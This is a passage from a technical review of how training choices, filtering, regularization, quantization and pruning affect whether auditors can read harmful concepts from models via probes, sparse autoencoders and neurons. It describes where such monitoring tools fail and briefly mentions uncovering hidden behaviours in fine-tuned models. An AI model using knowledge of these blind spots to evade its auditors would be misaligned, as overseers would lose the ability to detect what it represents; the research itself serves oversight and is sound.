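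An auditor can also use the relationship in reverse, to estimate what was in an undisclosed training set. Merullo and colleagues fitted a regression on OLMo that predicts a term's frequency from how linearly the model represents its relation, then applied it to GPT-J. For the answer terms, 65% of the predictions were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 42% when they used only the model's answer probabilities and accuracy. Individual predictions can be far off. The estimate for the constellation Boötes, queried through the star Arcturus, was 346 times too high.

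### Overlap that helps

Concepts in real text occur together in regular patterns, and a network can exploit this. Overlap may therefore be useful, although we have so far counted it as damage, as the entanglement measure does. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compress and then reconstruct lists of which of 10,000 words appeared in a stretch of Wikipedia text. Because they chose the words, they knew exactly which features the network had to store.

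Related words ended up with overlapping directions, and the overlap improved the reconstruction. "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, so when "December" is present, its overlap adds to the evidence for "Christmas". If all twelve months are present, as in a calendar, their contributions nearly cancel and the network doesn't falsely reconstruct "Christmas". The months also overlapped with each other, yet a linear decoder explained 98% of their variance. A concept can therefore have a high entanglement score and still be easy to read, so an auditor should also check a probe before treating the score as a measure of readability. Networks trained with weight decay used this kind of overlap more.

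Word frequency also mattered. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words to the required standard, while only a nonlinear decoder could recover another 4,073. This fits the theory reviewed by Shi and colleagues. For a single linear decoder to work on every combination of features, the layer's width must grow almost as the square of the number of features in a combination. Nonlinear methods that exploit the rarity of most features need a width roughly proportional to that number. Linear probes are therefore most likely to miss rare concepts.

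Helpful overlap can also make a concept's representation depend on context. Prieto and colleagues could reconstruct the word "Beatles" fairly well in ordinary passages, with more than half its variance explained, but reconstruction almost completely failed when they presented the word alone. The network had been relying on the band members' names and other words that usually appear nearby. A probe for a dangerous activity could depend on surrounding words in the same way. It would do well on test prompts that resemble the training text but miss the activity when someone describes it in an unfamiliar setting. At the extreme, *Toy Models of Superposition* found that correlated features sometimes merge into one. If harmful intent and alarming vocabulary always appeared together in the training data, a model might have no separate direction for intent.

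### Whether filtering hides what it removes

If models learn worse directions for rare concepts, filtering out harmful text to make a model safer should also make harmful concepts harder to detect inside it, and those are the concepts auditors most want to detect. Li and colleagues' result suggests this happens for toxicity at small scale. Other studies of filtered pretraining partly support it, though most were designed to study safety and used probes only as a check.

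Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. One model was trained only on safe text. For the others, the data also included requests paired with refusals, and harmful web pages that a language model had rewritten to explain the danger. The researchers added this material from the start, after 20% of training or after 60%. They then used linear probes on the last layer's activations to separate safe from unsafe web text.

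The probes did better when the rewritten text entered training earlier. The improvement was slight when the researchers only rewrote the text and larger when they also inserted a warning tag into harmful passages. The tag should help, because a model has to represent harmfulness in some form to predict when the tag comes next. An earlier start also meant more of this material in total, so the experiment doesn't separate timing from quantity, but either explanation supports the idea that exposure makes harm easier for probes to detect. The version without tags added only rewritten pages and refusals, so a developer can apparently get a slight gain without training on raw harmful text. The tagged version included harmful passages, which may account for part of its larger gain.

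Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found much less of a trade-off. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on data with the medical content removed. Their most effective version removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. The largest model trained this way did as badly on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computation. Yet linear probes on the filtered models were only slightly worse at telling medical tokens from other tokens than probes on an unfiltered model, and the gap narrowed as the models grew.

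Their explanation is that a probe on a filtered model can separate what the model has been trained on from what it hasn't. The probe can pick out medical terms because they are unfamiliar to the model. Toxicity is harder to detect this way because insults consist mostly of ordinary words, which appear often in harmless training text. If this explanation is right, such a probe might also flag harmless text from any other field that is rare in the training data.

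A probe can't use unfamiliarity to tell apart topics within the filtered field. Rathi and Radford also trained probes to distinguish neurology from infectious disease, using their 61-million-parameter models. The probes did much worse on the token-filtered models than on the unfiltered one, but not on models trained with whole documents removed. An auditor of a model filtered for dangerous biology might similarly be able to tell that a conversation concerns pathogens, but not whether it concerns vaccine production or making a virus more transmissible. The models tested were very small, and this gap might narrow with scale as the other gap did.

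How much such a loss matters depends on what the filter removed. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still lacked this knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove such knowledge because it comes from a small set of documents, but that a propensity such as toxicity survives filtering because it needs no precise knowledge. If the knowledge is gone, an auditor has less to look for. But filtering did not protect the models when an attacker put the missing information in the prompt. A monitor would then have to recognise a dangerous use of material that the model had hardly seen in training, and O'Brien and colleagues note that researchers have barely studied what such ignorance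 looks like inside a network.

Exposure during fine-tuning also seems to leave a readable trace. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen1.5 models that were fine-tuned on 1,000 harmful examples and then given safety training with models that received only the safety training. Both groups refused nearly all harmful requests. The researchers translated activations into lists of the twenty words they most strongly suggested, and counted the words that named a harmful goal or a means to it. The models with the harmful history generally had more of these words, but the difference was small. It was largest at 4 billion parameters, with roughly one extra word in every nine lists. The models with the harmful history also relapsed sooner when trained on harmful examples again.

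Filtering does not always improve safety enough to justify a loss of readability. *Safety Pretraining* (2025), by largely the same group as Sam and colleagues, measured how often attacks succeeded after harmless fine-tuning on mathematics. Training on only the safest text raised the success rate from 38.8% to 43.8%, while adding rewritten versions of the unsafe text lowered it to 33.6%. Sam and colleagues also found that, with ordinary sampling, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe of their base models. For toxicity and general harmfulness, rewriting unsafe text therefore seems better than removing it, for both safety and readability. The choice is harder for dangerous technical knowledge, because a rewritten passage that keeps the useful facts may also keep the dangerous ones.

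## How regularization changes the sparsity of features

Regularization influences how a model stores the concepts it learns from its training text. Researchers often call a readable representation "sparse", but they use the word for at least three properties, and a model can have one without the others.

Feature sparsity means few features are active at once. A photograph of a stop sign might activate only the features for red, octagons and lettering among the thousands in the model. Localisation means each feature involves few units, so an auditor can find the octagon feature in one or two neurons instead of a pattern across hundreds. Weight sparsity means most weights are zero. Weight-sparse training forces most weights to zero in the hope of producing simpler circuits, whereas ordinary weight decay makes weights small but rarely exactly zero.

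Two neurons are enough to show that feature sparsity and localisation can come apart. Suppose a layer stores two features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, and the rest of the model reads the layer linearly. The layer can give each feature its own neuron, or it can rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

$$(f_1,\; f_2) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \left(\frac{f_1+f_2}{\sqrt{2}},\; \frac{f_1-f_2}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

In both arrangements, the features are equally sparse, their directions are at right angles, and a linear reader recovers them exactly, so the loss can be identical. But after the rotation, both neurons respond to both features. As Shi and colleagues point out, a polysemantic neuron (one that responds to several features) is therefore not proof of superposition. A neuron can also become polysemantic by chance, if its random starting weights make it respond to two features and training strengthens both responses,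 even though the layer has neurons to spare.

Weight decay by itself doesn't push features to line up with neurons, because it penalises squared weights, and the weights that produce these two arrangements have the same sum of squares, 2. A penalty on absolute weights does push features to line up, since the absolute weights sum to 2 in the unrotated arrangement and 2.83 in the rotated one. A penalty on absolute activations has the same effect. When $f_1$ alone is active at strength 1, the absolute activations sum to 1 before the rotation and 1.41 after it. A nonlinearity can also push features to line up with neurons. ReLU, a common one, replaces negative values with zero, so after the rotation, $f_2$ alone at full strength would look exactly like both features at half strength.

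### Weight decay

For *Weight Decay Shapes Representation Geometry*, a study from a 2026 machine-learning workshop, researchers trained 64 very small vision transformers (image classifiers with the same basic architecture as language models) to recognise traffic signs. They varied the training settings and fitted SAEs to the resulting models. Weight decay influenced the SAEs' behaviour more than any other setting. When they changed weight decay alone, the SAE switched from reusing the same small set of features to using a diverse set once weight decay passed a sharp threshold near 0.01.

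An auditor with an SAE for one of the low-decay models would see much the same features for a stop sign and a speed limit, and would learn little about how the model distinguishes them. The SAEs also differed in how faithfully they captured the model. Researchers test this by replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measuring how much of its performance the model keeps. In deep layers, the model kept more when each SAE feature responded to one kind of thing and when fewer features were "dead", meaning they never activated. The study therefore measures how well an SAE can describe a model, which depends on feature sparsity but doesn't measure it directly. An SAE produces sparse features by design, so one can infer little about the model from the number active at once.

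Why might there be a threshold? In its common form, weight decay multiplies every weight by $1-\eta\gamma$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ the decay strength. After $T$ steps, a weight that the training data does nothing to maintain has shrunk by a factor of about

$$e^{-\eta\gamma T}.$$

With a learning rate of 0.001 and 100,000 steps, such a weight keeps 90% of its starting value at a decay of 0.001, 37% at 0.01 and almost nothing at 0.1. Below the threshold, the model's activations may therefore still contain a lot of variation left over from random initialisation. An SAE has to reconstruct that variation too, and may use its features for a few large directions that every image shares. This mechanism is a conjecture, but researchers could test it by training for ten times as long, which should lower the threshold about tenfold. Alternatively, the low-decay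 models may have learned the task less well.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied weight decay in a toy network whose features they knew. The network compressed 1,000 features, some common and others rare, into a layer of 10 to 100 dimensions and then reconstructed them. Each feature had its own row in the weight matrix, and the row's length ended up near 1 for stored features and near 0 for dropped ones. With strong decay, the network stored roughly as many features as the layer had dimensions. With very weak decay, or with negative decay that pulled every row towards length 1, it stored nearly all 1,000 as overlapping features.

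A simplified version of this network shows which features disappear. Suppose a feature occurs with frequency $p$ and has a direction to itself, of length $w$. The network reconstructs the feature at $w^2$ times its true strength, which gives an average squared error of $\frac{4}{3}p(1-w^2)^2$, where 4/3 is the mean square of an active feature's value. Gradient descent lengthens the direction at a rate of $\frac{16}{3}pw(1-w^2)$, and weight decay shortens it at a rate of $\gamma w$. The two balance when

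$$1-w^2=\frac{3\gamma}{16\,p}.$$

If $p$ is below $3\gamma/16$, they can't balance at any positive length, and the feature shrinks to zero. At a decay of 0.1, this happens to features that occur in fewer than about one example in 53. The exact cutoff doesn't apply to the real experiments, because the calculation ignores interference between features and Liu and colleagues used an optimizer that rescales gradients. But the calculation shows why weight decay removes rare features first.

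In this toy network, strong decay makes the stored features easier to read because there are fewer of them, but an auditor looking for a rare feature might find that the model doesn't represent it. Strong decay also hurts performance, since at the same width the networks with more superposition had lower loss. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest that developers could improve small models by encouraging superposition, for instance with methods that keep training stable without weight decay. A developer who followed this advice to save money might unintentionally make features overlap more.

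It is not yet known whether weight decay controls superposition in language models. Liu and colleagues measured four families of language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, but did not vary their weight decay. In the output layer, where each token has its own direction, the average squared overlap was roughly one divided by the model's width, as in the strongly superposed toy networks. For a width of 4,096, a typical overlap is therefore about 1/64. These models were in strong superposition without negative weight decay. Liu and colleagues suspect that the usual language-model loss is partly responsible, because a model can lower this loss by keeping a direction even for a rare token.

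The toy and vision results are hard to reconcile, because more weight decay left the toy network with fewer features but gave the vision SAEs a more diverse set. Both could hold if decay removes weak, overlapping features and the remaining ones are easier for an SAE to separate. This is difficult to check because nobody knows the true features of the vision models. The data also matters. Features in the toy network occurred independently, so overlap only caused errors. Prieto and colleagues instead trained networks on words that tend to occur together, and found that weight decay increased helpful overlap.

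### Dropout and activation penalties

Researchers have compared the readability of image networks since at least Network Dissection (2017), which counts how many neurons match a concept labelled in a large set of images. It misses neurons that match concepts outside this fixed list of labels. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, avoid the list by using a second vision model to measure similarity. They collect the 50 images that most activate each neuron, crop each image to the relevant part, and use the second model to convert each crop into a vector $v_i$.

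A neuron's clarity is the average cosine similarity between its image vectors:

$$\text{clarity} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\cos(v_i,v_j).$$

If a neuron responds only to flamingo feathers, the vectors of its images are similar and its clarity is high. To measure polysemanticity, Dreyer and colleagues split the images into two clusters, add up the vectors in each, and subtract the cosine between the two sums from 1. To measure redundancy, they find each neuron's most similar partner and average these similarities over the layer. Low redundancy is closest to the form of sparsity called localisation, because few neurons respond to the same kind of thing. In tests with paid online participants, people's judgements of clarity, polysemanticity and similarity correlated with the computed scores at above 0.74.

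Dreyer and colleagues then trained four convolutional networks on a small subset of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and varied the training. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, 40% of them in these experiments, so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any one neuron. Separately, they added a penalty on the activations of the layer they were measuring. The table shows the change in each score, in percentage points, compared with ordinary training.

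| Network | Dropout: clarity | Dropout: polysemanticity | Dropout: redundancy | Penalty: clarity | Penalty: polysemanticity | Penalty: redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | −1.0 | +0.4 | −0.9 | +15.2 | −24.5 | −39.6 |
| ResNet50 | +0.8 | +0.3 | +0.7 | +8.7 | −1.6 | −18.4 |
| VGG-13 | +5.3 | +0.4 | +3.5 | +10.3 | −0.1 | −28.7 |
| VGG-13 with batch normalization | +4.1 | −6.3 | +2.5 | +12.4 | −13.0 | +3.7 |

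Dropout hardly affected the ResNets, but it made the neurons in the VGG networks both easier to interpret and more redundant. The redundancy makes sense because dropout can remove any neuron during training, so the network benefits from having others that can replace it. In one VGG network trained without dropout, a neuron responded to both feathers and sunsets. Its closest match in the network trained with dropout responded only to flamingo feathers. An auditor would find the second neuron easier to name, but would also be more likely to overlook another neuron that does the same job.

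The differences for the ResNets are too small to interpret. ResNet50 trained with apparently the same default recipe had clarity scores from 44.3% to 47.7% across comparisons, a wider range than the effect of dropout on that network. The VGG baselines varied by less than a point, so their gains of four and five points with dropout look real. Whether dropout noticeably affected readability therefore depended on the architecture, and a developer can't assume that a result from one family applies to another.

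The activation penalty had much larger effects. It is the average size of the activations $Z_i$ that are not zero:

$$L_{\text{sparse}}=\frac{1}{k^{+}}\sum_i |Z_i|,$$

where $k^{+}$ is the number of active neurons. Training pushes every active neuron towards zero with equal force, whatever its strength, so weak responses disappear first. When fewer neurons are active, the push on each is stronger. Clarity rose in all four networks. The other scores mostly improved too, though polysemanticity barely moved in two networks and redundancy rose in one. This fits the two-neuron example, in which an absolute-value penalty favoured giving each feature its own neuron. Developers would normally add such a penalty because they want sparse activations, so dropout is the better example of a side effect.

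Dreyer and colleagues also varied the task, training some networks only to tell animals from objects and others to name the specific class. The harder task of naming the class increased clarity in every network, for example from 30% to 44% in ResNet50, and reduced redundancy, but it increased polysemanticity in three of the four. Random crops and flips of the training images had no consistent effect, although they raised clarity from 34% to 42% in plain VGG-13. With longer training, the scores changed mostly in the first 100 passes through the data. Redundancy generally fell, and clarity fell slightly in some networks.

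Dreyer and colleagues' result for longer training conflicts with another of their comparisons, in which a more thoroughly trained ResNet50 had clearer neurons than the standard one. They suggest that networks trained on the small subset may have memorised it. If so, the same training setting can have opposite effects on readability depending on the amount of data, and results from small experiments are a weak guide to large models.

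Differences in architecture also limit how far these results apply to language models. Among networks trained on the full ImageNet, neurons were less clear in vision transformers than in ResNets. Dreyer and colleagues attribute the difference to ReLU, which ResNets use and vision transformers often don't. Most recent language models don't use it either. Dreyer and colleagues left weight decay to future work, so their experiments can't confirm the threshold in the traffic-sign study.

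### How far to trust the SAE results

An SAE is itself a trained network, so a difference between two models' SAE features may come from the SAEs rather than the models. Jedryszek and Crook (2026) note in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* that the features an SAE learns can vary substantially with its random seed, the number that fixes its random starting point. An auditor who trains one SAE before a change to the model and another after it therefore can't attribute every difference in features to the change.

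Applying regularization to the SAE instead of the model can reduce this problem. On images of handwritten digits, Jedryszek and Crook found that an L2 penalty, which penalises squared weights much as weight decay does, produced a core of closely matching features. Combined with two standard constraints on the SAE's weights, the penalty greatly increased agreement between SAEs trained from different seeds. But agreement doesn't prove that the model uses those features, since a constraint could lead every SAE to the same wrong features.

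SAEs can also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, as can probes and even causal analyses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes these failures, citing Heap and colleagues (2025) for SAEs. Its title refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it pictures of people, and standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. Shi and colleagues discuss related work in which SAEs whose feature directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

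These objections weaken a claim about a single model more than a comparison between models. Even if SAEs find plausible features everywhere, that doesn't explain why they found a diverse set above a weight decay of 0.01 and a repetitive one below it. Gohil, Sheng and Feng's *ViSAEBench* also gives some reason to think that the underlying model matters. It compared 60 SAEs on five vision transformers and found that the choice of transformer accounted for most of the variation in SAE quality. However, its measures of quality disagreed with one another, so a study using only one could reach a conclusion that another would contradict.

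To make the threshold convincing, researchers would need to train several SAEs with different seeds on each model and run the same analysis on untrained copies of the models. If the diversity of features changed more with weight decay than with the seed, and the untrained copies showed no such change, the effect would have to come from something the models learned.

### Reading neurons without an SAE

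Researchers can avoid the variation between SAEs by studying neurons, which are part of the model. They turned to SAEs because neurons seemed hopelessly mixed, but several studies from late 2026 dispute that neurons are so mixed. The longest argument is *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves and estimates that, in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these halves have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. The figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job.

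Early researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image classifier. Cammarata retrained it with ordinary architectural improvements, at the same size and on the same data, and 99–100% of those neurons became easy to interpret. Engineers had introduced such improvements to help deep layers learn, so in this case a routine choice made a model more auditable by accident. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as all cars instead of one type, but didn't combine unrelated ones, although the theory of superposition would predict more mixing in smaller models.

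Part of the disagreement is about how to judge a neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds both to a question about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and to one about the author of a gospel (John). In both cases it makes "John" more likely as the next word, though it looks polysemantic if judged only by its inputs. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

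Measures like those in SemanticLens are based only on the inputs that activate a neuron most, so they might classify the "John" neuron as mixed and could be misleading about how a regularizer affects what neurons do. The neuron studies don't show this effect because they examine language models that are already trained, while all the experiments described here that vary weight decay, dropout or an activation penalty use image classifiers or toy networks. Training a small language model at several levels of weight decay and comparing what its neurons contribute would test the effect without an SAE.

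Researchers can also measure activation sparsity directly on neurons instead of features. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only some of its subnetworks, called experts, for each token. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those experts to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Given short descriptions of the neurons, a judge model could also tell text that would activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. They still found that some neurons were genuinely polysemantic.

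Other models need a larger share of their neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the largest model was the sparsest by share, needing 21.5% of its neurons compared with 37.9% for the smallest. But the largest model has many more neurons in total, so it needs about twenty times as many per token, and an auditor who wants to account for one of its predictions has to examine all of them.

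Readable neurons aren't always the best auditing tools. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used individual neurons, chosen by an AI agent or a simple similarity search, to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so an auditor with good labels would still do better to train a probe. Neurons are more useful when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. Shone and Dunlap found that they helped uncover hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

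## Whether features survive quantization and pruning

Researchers usually train SAEs on a full-precision model, but many people run a compressed copy of it, and developers rarely check whether the copy has the same features. The frozen probes in Duan's benchmark lost almost no AUC under quantization, but each detected a single, fairly prominent property, whereas an SAE has thousands of features, many of them faint.

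The simplest way to quantize a model is round-to-nearest, which replaces each weight with the closest value on an evenly spaced grid. If a group of weights $w_i$ shares one scale and each weight gets $b$ bits, the new weights are

$$\hat w_i = s\cdot\text{round}\!\left(\frac{w_i}{s}\right),\qquad s=\frac{\max_i |w_i|}{2^{b-1}-1}.$$

At 4 bits, the weights 0.70, −0.33, 0.12 and 0.04 have a step $s$ of 0.70/7 = 0.10 and become 0.70, −0.30, 0.10 and 0. At 8 bits, the step is 0.0055, and they become 0.700, −0.331, 0.121 and 0.039. A single large weight can make the rounding much less accurate for the rest. If the first weight were 7.0, the 4-bit step would be 1.0 and the other three would all become 0. More careful methods reduce this problem by giving small blocks of weights their own scale, keeping outliers at higher precision, or adjusting some weights to compensate for errors in others.

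### Following each feature through the rounding

To see what rounding does to features, Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, kept one SAE fixed and changed only the model, so differences between SAE seeds couldn't affect the result. Duan ran the same Wikipedia text through the original model and the rounded one, passed both sets of activations to the same SAE, and recorded how strongly each feature responded at every token. If $x$ and $y$ are a feature's activations across all the tokens before and after rounding, its stability is their correlation, which is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations:

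$$c=\frac{\text{cov}(x,y)}{\text{sd}(x)\,\text{sd}(y)}.$$

Duan counts a feature as surviving if $c$ is above 0.9, damaged if below 0.5, and degraded in between. The counts cover only active features, those that responded to more than one token in a thousand in the original model. Pythia-70M, a very small research model, had about 5,700 of these, and Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, had about 7,100. The table also gives the change in perplexity, the usual measure of damage from compression. Perplexity is the exponential of the model's average loss per token, so lower is better.

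| Bits | Pythia: survived | Pythia: damaged | Pythia: perplexity | Gemma: survived | Gemma: damaged | Gemma: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | 0% | +1.0% | 99.1% | 0% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | 0% | +2.3% | 81.3% | 0% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | 1.0% | +14.7% | 51.3% | 0% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | 12.6% | +71.2% | 27.7% | 5.9% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | 37.7% | +371.1% | 12.4% | 54.7% | +46.1% |

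The 7-bit Gemma had 5.6% lower perplexity than the original, even though 18.7% of its active features had degraded. An engineer who looked only at perplexity would therefore prefer the 7-bit model. When Duan measured perplexity again with a longer context, it was also 3.5% lower at 6 bits, although only 51.3% of the features had survived. Most of the others were blurred rather than destroyed, and none had a correlation below 0.5.

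The improvement in Gemma's perplexity is hard to interpret. It was reproducible, since perplexity fell by 6.3% to 6.7% on five random samples of the text. But the original model's perplexity was 459 on short blocks of text and 46 with the longer context, both very high for a model of this size. Something in the setup probably made the model predict badly before any compression, and rounding may have partly offset it. Pythia provides less dramatic but more reliable evidence. At 7 bits, its perplexity rose by only 2.3% while 13.7% of its features degraded.

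The survival rates also depend heavily on the layer measured and the cutoff for counting a feature as surviving. The Pythia figures in the table come from layer 4. At layer 2 of the same model, 99.95% of features survived at 6 bits and 94.7% at 5 bits. Rounding errors accumulate from layer to layer, which may account for some of this difference. At layer 4 and 6 bits, 80% of features survived with a cutoff of 0.8, but only 44% with a cutoff of 0.95. An auditor therefore can't treat 51.3% or 62.4% as a general figure for 6-bit rounding.

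### Why strong features survive

Suppose rounding adds noise of variance $\nu$ to a feature of variance $\sigma^2$, and the noise is unrelated to the feature. The correlation between the old and new activations is then

$$c=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\nu/\sigma^2}}.$$

A feature's correlation stays above 0.9 only if the noise variance is below 23% of the feature's own variance. Removing one bit roughly doubles the rounding step, which quadruples the variance of the errors in the weights. If the noise variance in the activations grew at the same rate, a feature with a correlation of 0.97 at 7 bits would fall to 0.89 at 6 bits, just below the cutoff. Pythia's median feature roughly followed this pattern. Its correlation fell from 0.992 at 8 bits to 0.980 at 7, 0.940 at 6, 0.850 at 5 and 0.636 at 4, which implies that the noise variance grew by a factor of 2.5 to 3.8 with each bit removed.

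The formula also suggests that strong features should survive best, because a similar amount of noise is a smaller share of their variance. Duan found that the best single predictor of survival was a feature's peak activation, its strongest response anywhere in the text. At 6 bits, 13% of Pythia's features in the lowest quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 96% in the highest quarter. For Gemma, the figures were 5% and 92%. A classifier using four simple statistics from the original model predicted which features would survive, with an AUC of 0.92 for Pythia and 0.97 for Gemma. An auditor could therefore list the fragile features before anyone compresses the model.

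Features that responded often were more likely to degrade than rare ones. A possible reason is that SAEs set weak responses to zero. A rare feature is usually far enough below its threshold that a little noise changes nothing, but the same noise can switch a feature near its threshold on or off.

### Why the total error can stay flat

*Understanding the effects of compression on model performance and interpretability*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports much more reassuring results. It applies existing SAEs to compressed versions of Gemma 3 and measures the share of activation variance that the SAEs fail to reconstruct. For the 4-billion-parameter model, this error was 0.35% at full precision and 0.38% at both 8 and 4 bits. For the 12-billion-parameter model, it was 0.42% at full precision, 0.41% at 8 bits and 0.44% at 4 bits.

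The quantizers explain part of the difference. The post's 4-bit format, NF4, gives each small block of weights its own scale and places more of its levels near zero, where most weights lie. NF4 raised the two models' loss by 2.0% and 2.7%. Duan used one scale for each output channel, so one outlier could affect a whole row of weights. At 4 bits, this raised the loss by about 6% in Gemma-2-2B and 37% in Pythia.

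Even with the same quantizer, total error can stay low while a feature's correlation falls, because a few large components account for most of the variance. Suppose the activations have a total variance of 100 and one feature has a variance of 1. If rounding adds noise of variance 0.5 to that feature, the total error rises by at most 0.5 percentage points, but the feature's correlation falls to $1/\sqrt{1.5}$, or 0.82, so it no longer counts as surviving. The same noise on a component of variance 50 would leave a correlation of 0.995.

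Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, give some direct evidence that the noise falls largely outside the strongest components. They quantized Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits with GPTQ, a method that corrects for rounding errors during quantization, and studied facts that the model got wrong after quantization. Fifty directions carried more than 90% of the activations' energy. The main directions of the rounding error overlapped with these by only about 0.3, where 1 means the two sets span the same space. This suggests that much of the noise affects weaker components, though the noise isn't random, since the overlap expected by chance is only about 0.01.

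However, large components can't fully explain the flat results for Gemma 3. An extra 0.5 percentage points would have more than doubled the SAE's error, which rose by at most 0.03 points. The results are also flat because the post compares each reconstruction with the compressed model's activations, not the original's. If rounding halves a feature's activation, the SAE can reconstruct the weaker activation just as accurately, leaving the error unchanged.

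A check in the post suggests that something like this happened. Compression changed the activations by 1.10 to 1.87 times the SAE's own reconstruction error. The SAE was fixed, so if its features' activations had stayed the same, its reconstructions would have too, and the error should have risen noticeably. The error barely rose, so the features must have responded differently, changing the reconstructions along with the activations. The post presents the small increase as good news for reusing SAEs, and it is, because the same dictionary still describes the compressed model. But the post doesn't compare individual features, so an auditor who relies on a particular feature still has to check that feature on identical text.

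### When a direction has really moved

Researchers also test quantization by comparing one direction, such as the refusal direction, before and after. The usual measure is the cosine between the two estimates. But two estimates of the same direction from different prompts also disagree a little, so a cosine means little without a noise floor. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, gives a formula for the expected cosine between two such estimates from the same model:

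$$\mathbb{E}[\cos]\approx\frac{1}{1+4/\kappa},\qquad \kappa=\frac{n\rho^2}{d}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of prompts in each class, $d$ is the width of the layer, and $\rho$ is the distance between the class averages divided by the typical spread of activations along one dimension. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with 89 prompts per class, $\rho$ was about 61 and $d$ was 1,536, which gives a floor of 0.982.

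Varshney found a cosine of 0.9999 between the full-precision and 8-bit refusal directions. This could exceed the noise floor, the cosine between estimates from different halves of the prompts, because both estimates used the same prompts and so shared most of their sampling error. At 4 bits, the cosine with the full-precision direction was 0.965, an angle of about 15 degrees. The floor within the 4-bit model averaged 0.980, with a spread of 0.005, so the direction had moved by more than sampling noise could explain. An earlier study of Llama-2-7B reported a cosine of 0.996 after quantization, but not the number of prompts. With 512 or more, the floor could be just as high.

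Probe rankings can stay stable even when a feature's direction moves, because a rotation of 15 degrees keeps 97% of the separation along the old direction. The probe's threshold may still need to be adjusted. In a simulation by Varshney, shifting every score by the same amount lowered accuracy at a fixed threshold from 0.735 to 0.550 without changing the AUC. Choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the lost accuracy, but only 17–37% when the simulated damage weakened the signal instead of shifting the scores.

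### What pruning does to features

Magnitude pruning sets the smallest weights to zero. A method called Wanda also considers how strong the input to each weight usually is, and scores a weight as

$$|w_{ij}|\cdot\lVert x_j\rVert,$$

where $x_j$ collects the weight's inputs over a sample of text. A weight of 0.1 whose inputs have a norm of 10 scores 1, while a weight of 0.5 whose inputs have a norm of 1 scores 0.5. Wanda would remove the weight of 0.5 first, and magnitude pruning would remove the weight of 0.1.

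Pruning and rounding mostly affect the same features. Duan pruned Pythia and Gemma by magnitude until each model's perplexity was roughly the same as after 6-bit rounding, which meant removing about one weight in six. Of the features lost under at least one of the two treatments, 86% in Pythia and 79% in Gemma were lost under both. This fits the idea that a feature's survival depends more on its strength than on the kind of damage.

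Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) studied pruning in more detail, with a different method, in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*. They trained a new SAE on each pruned model and compared its features with those of an SAE trained on the original model. They counted two features as a match if each was the other's nearest neighbour and the cosine between their directions was at least 0.7.

| Model and share of weights removed | Features matched: magnitude | Features matched: Wanda | Perplexity: original | Perplexity: magnitude | Perplexity: Wanda |
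|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, 30% | 52.1% | 66.9% | 64 | 333 | 822 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 30% | 21.3% | 79.4% | 410 | 2,359 | 489 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 50% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 18 | 2,583 | 53 |

Wanda preserved more features in every case. In Gemma 2 and Llama it also damaged the model's predictions much less, so a developer who chose it for performance would preserve more features by accident. In Gemma 3, however, it damaged predictions more. Perplexity is therefore a poor way to judge which pruning method is better for an auditor.

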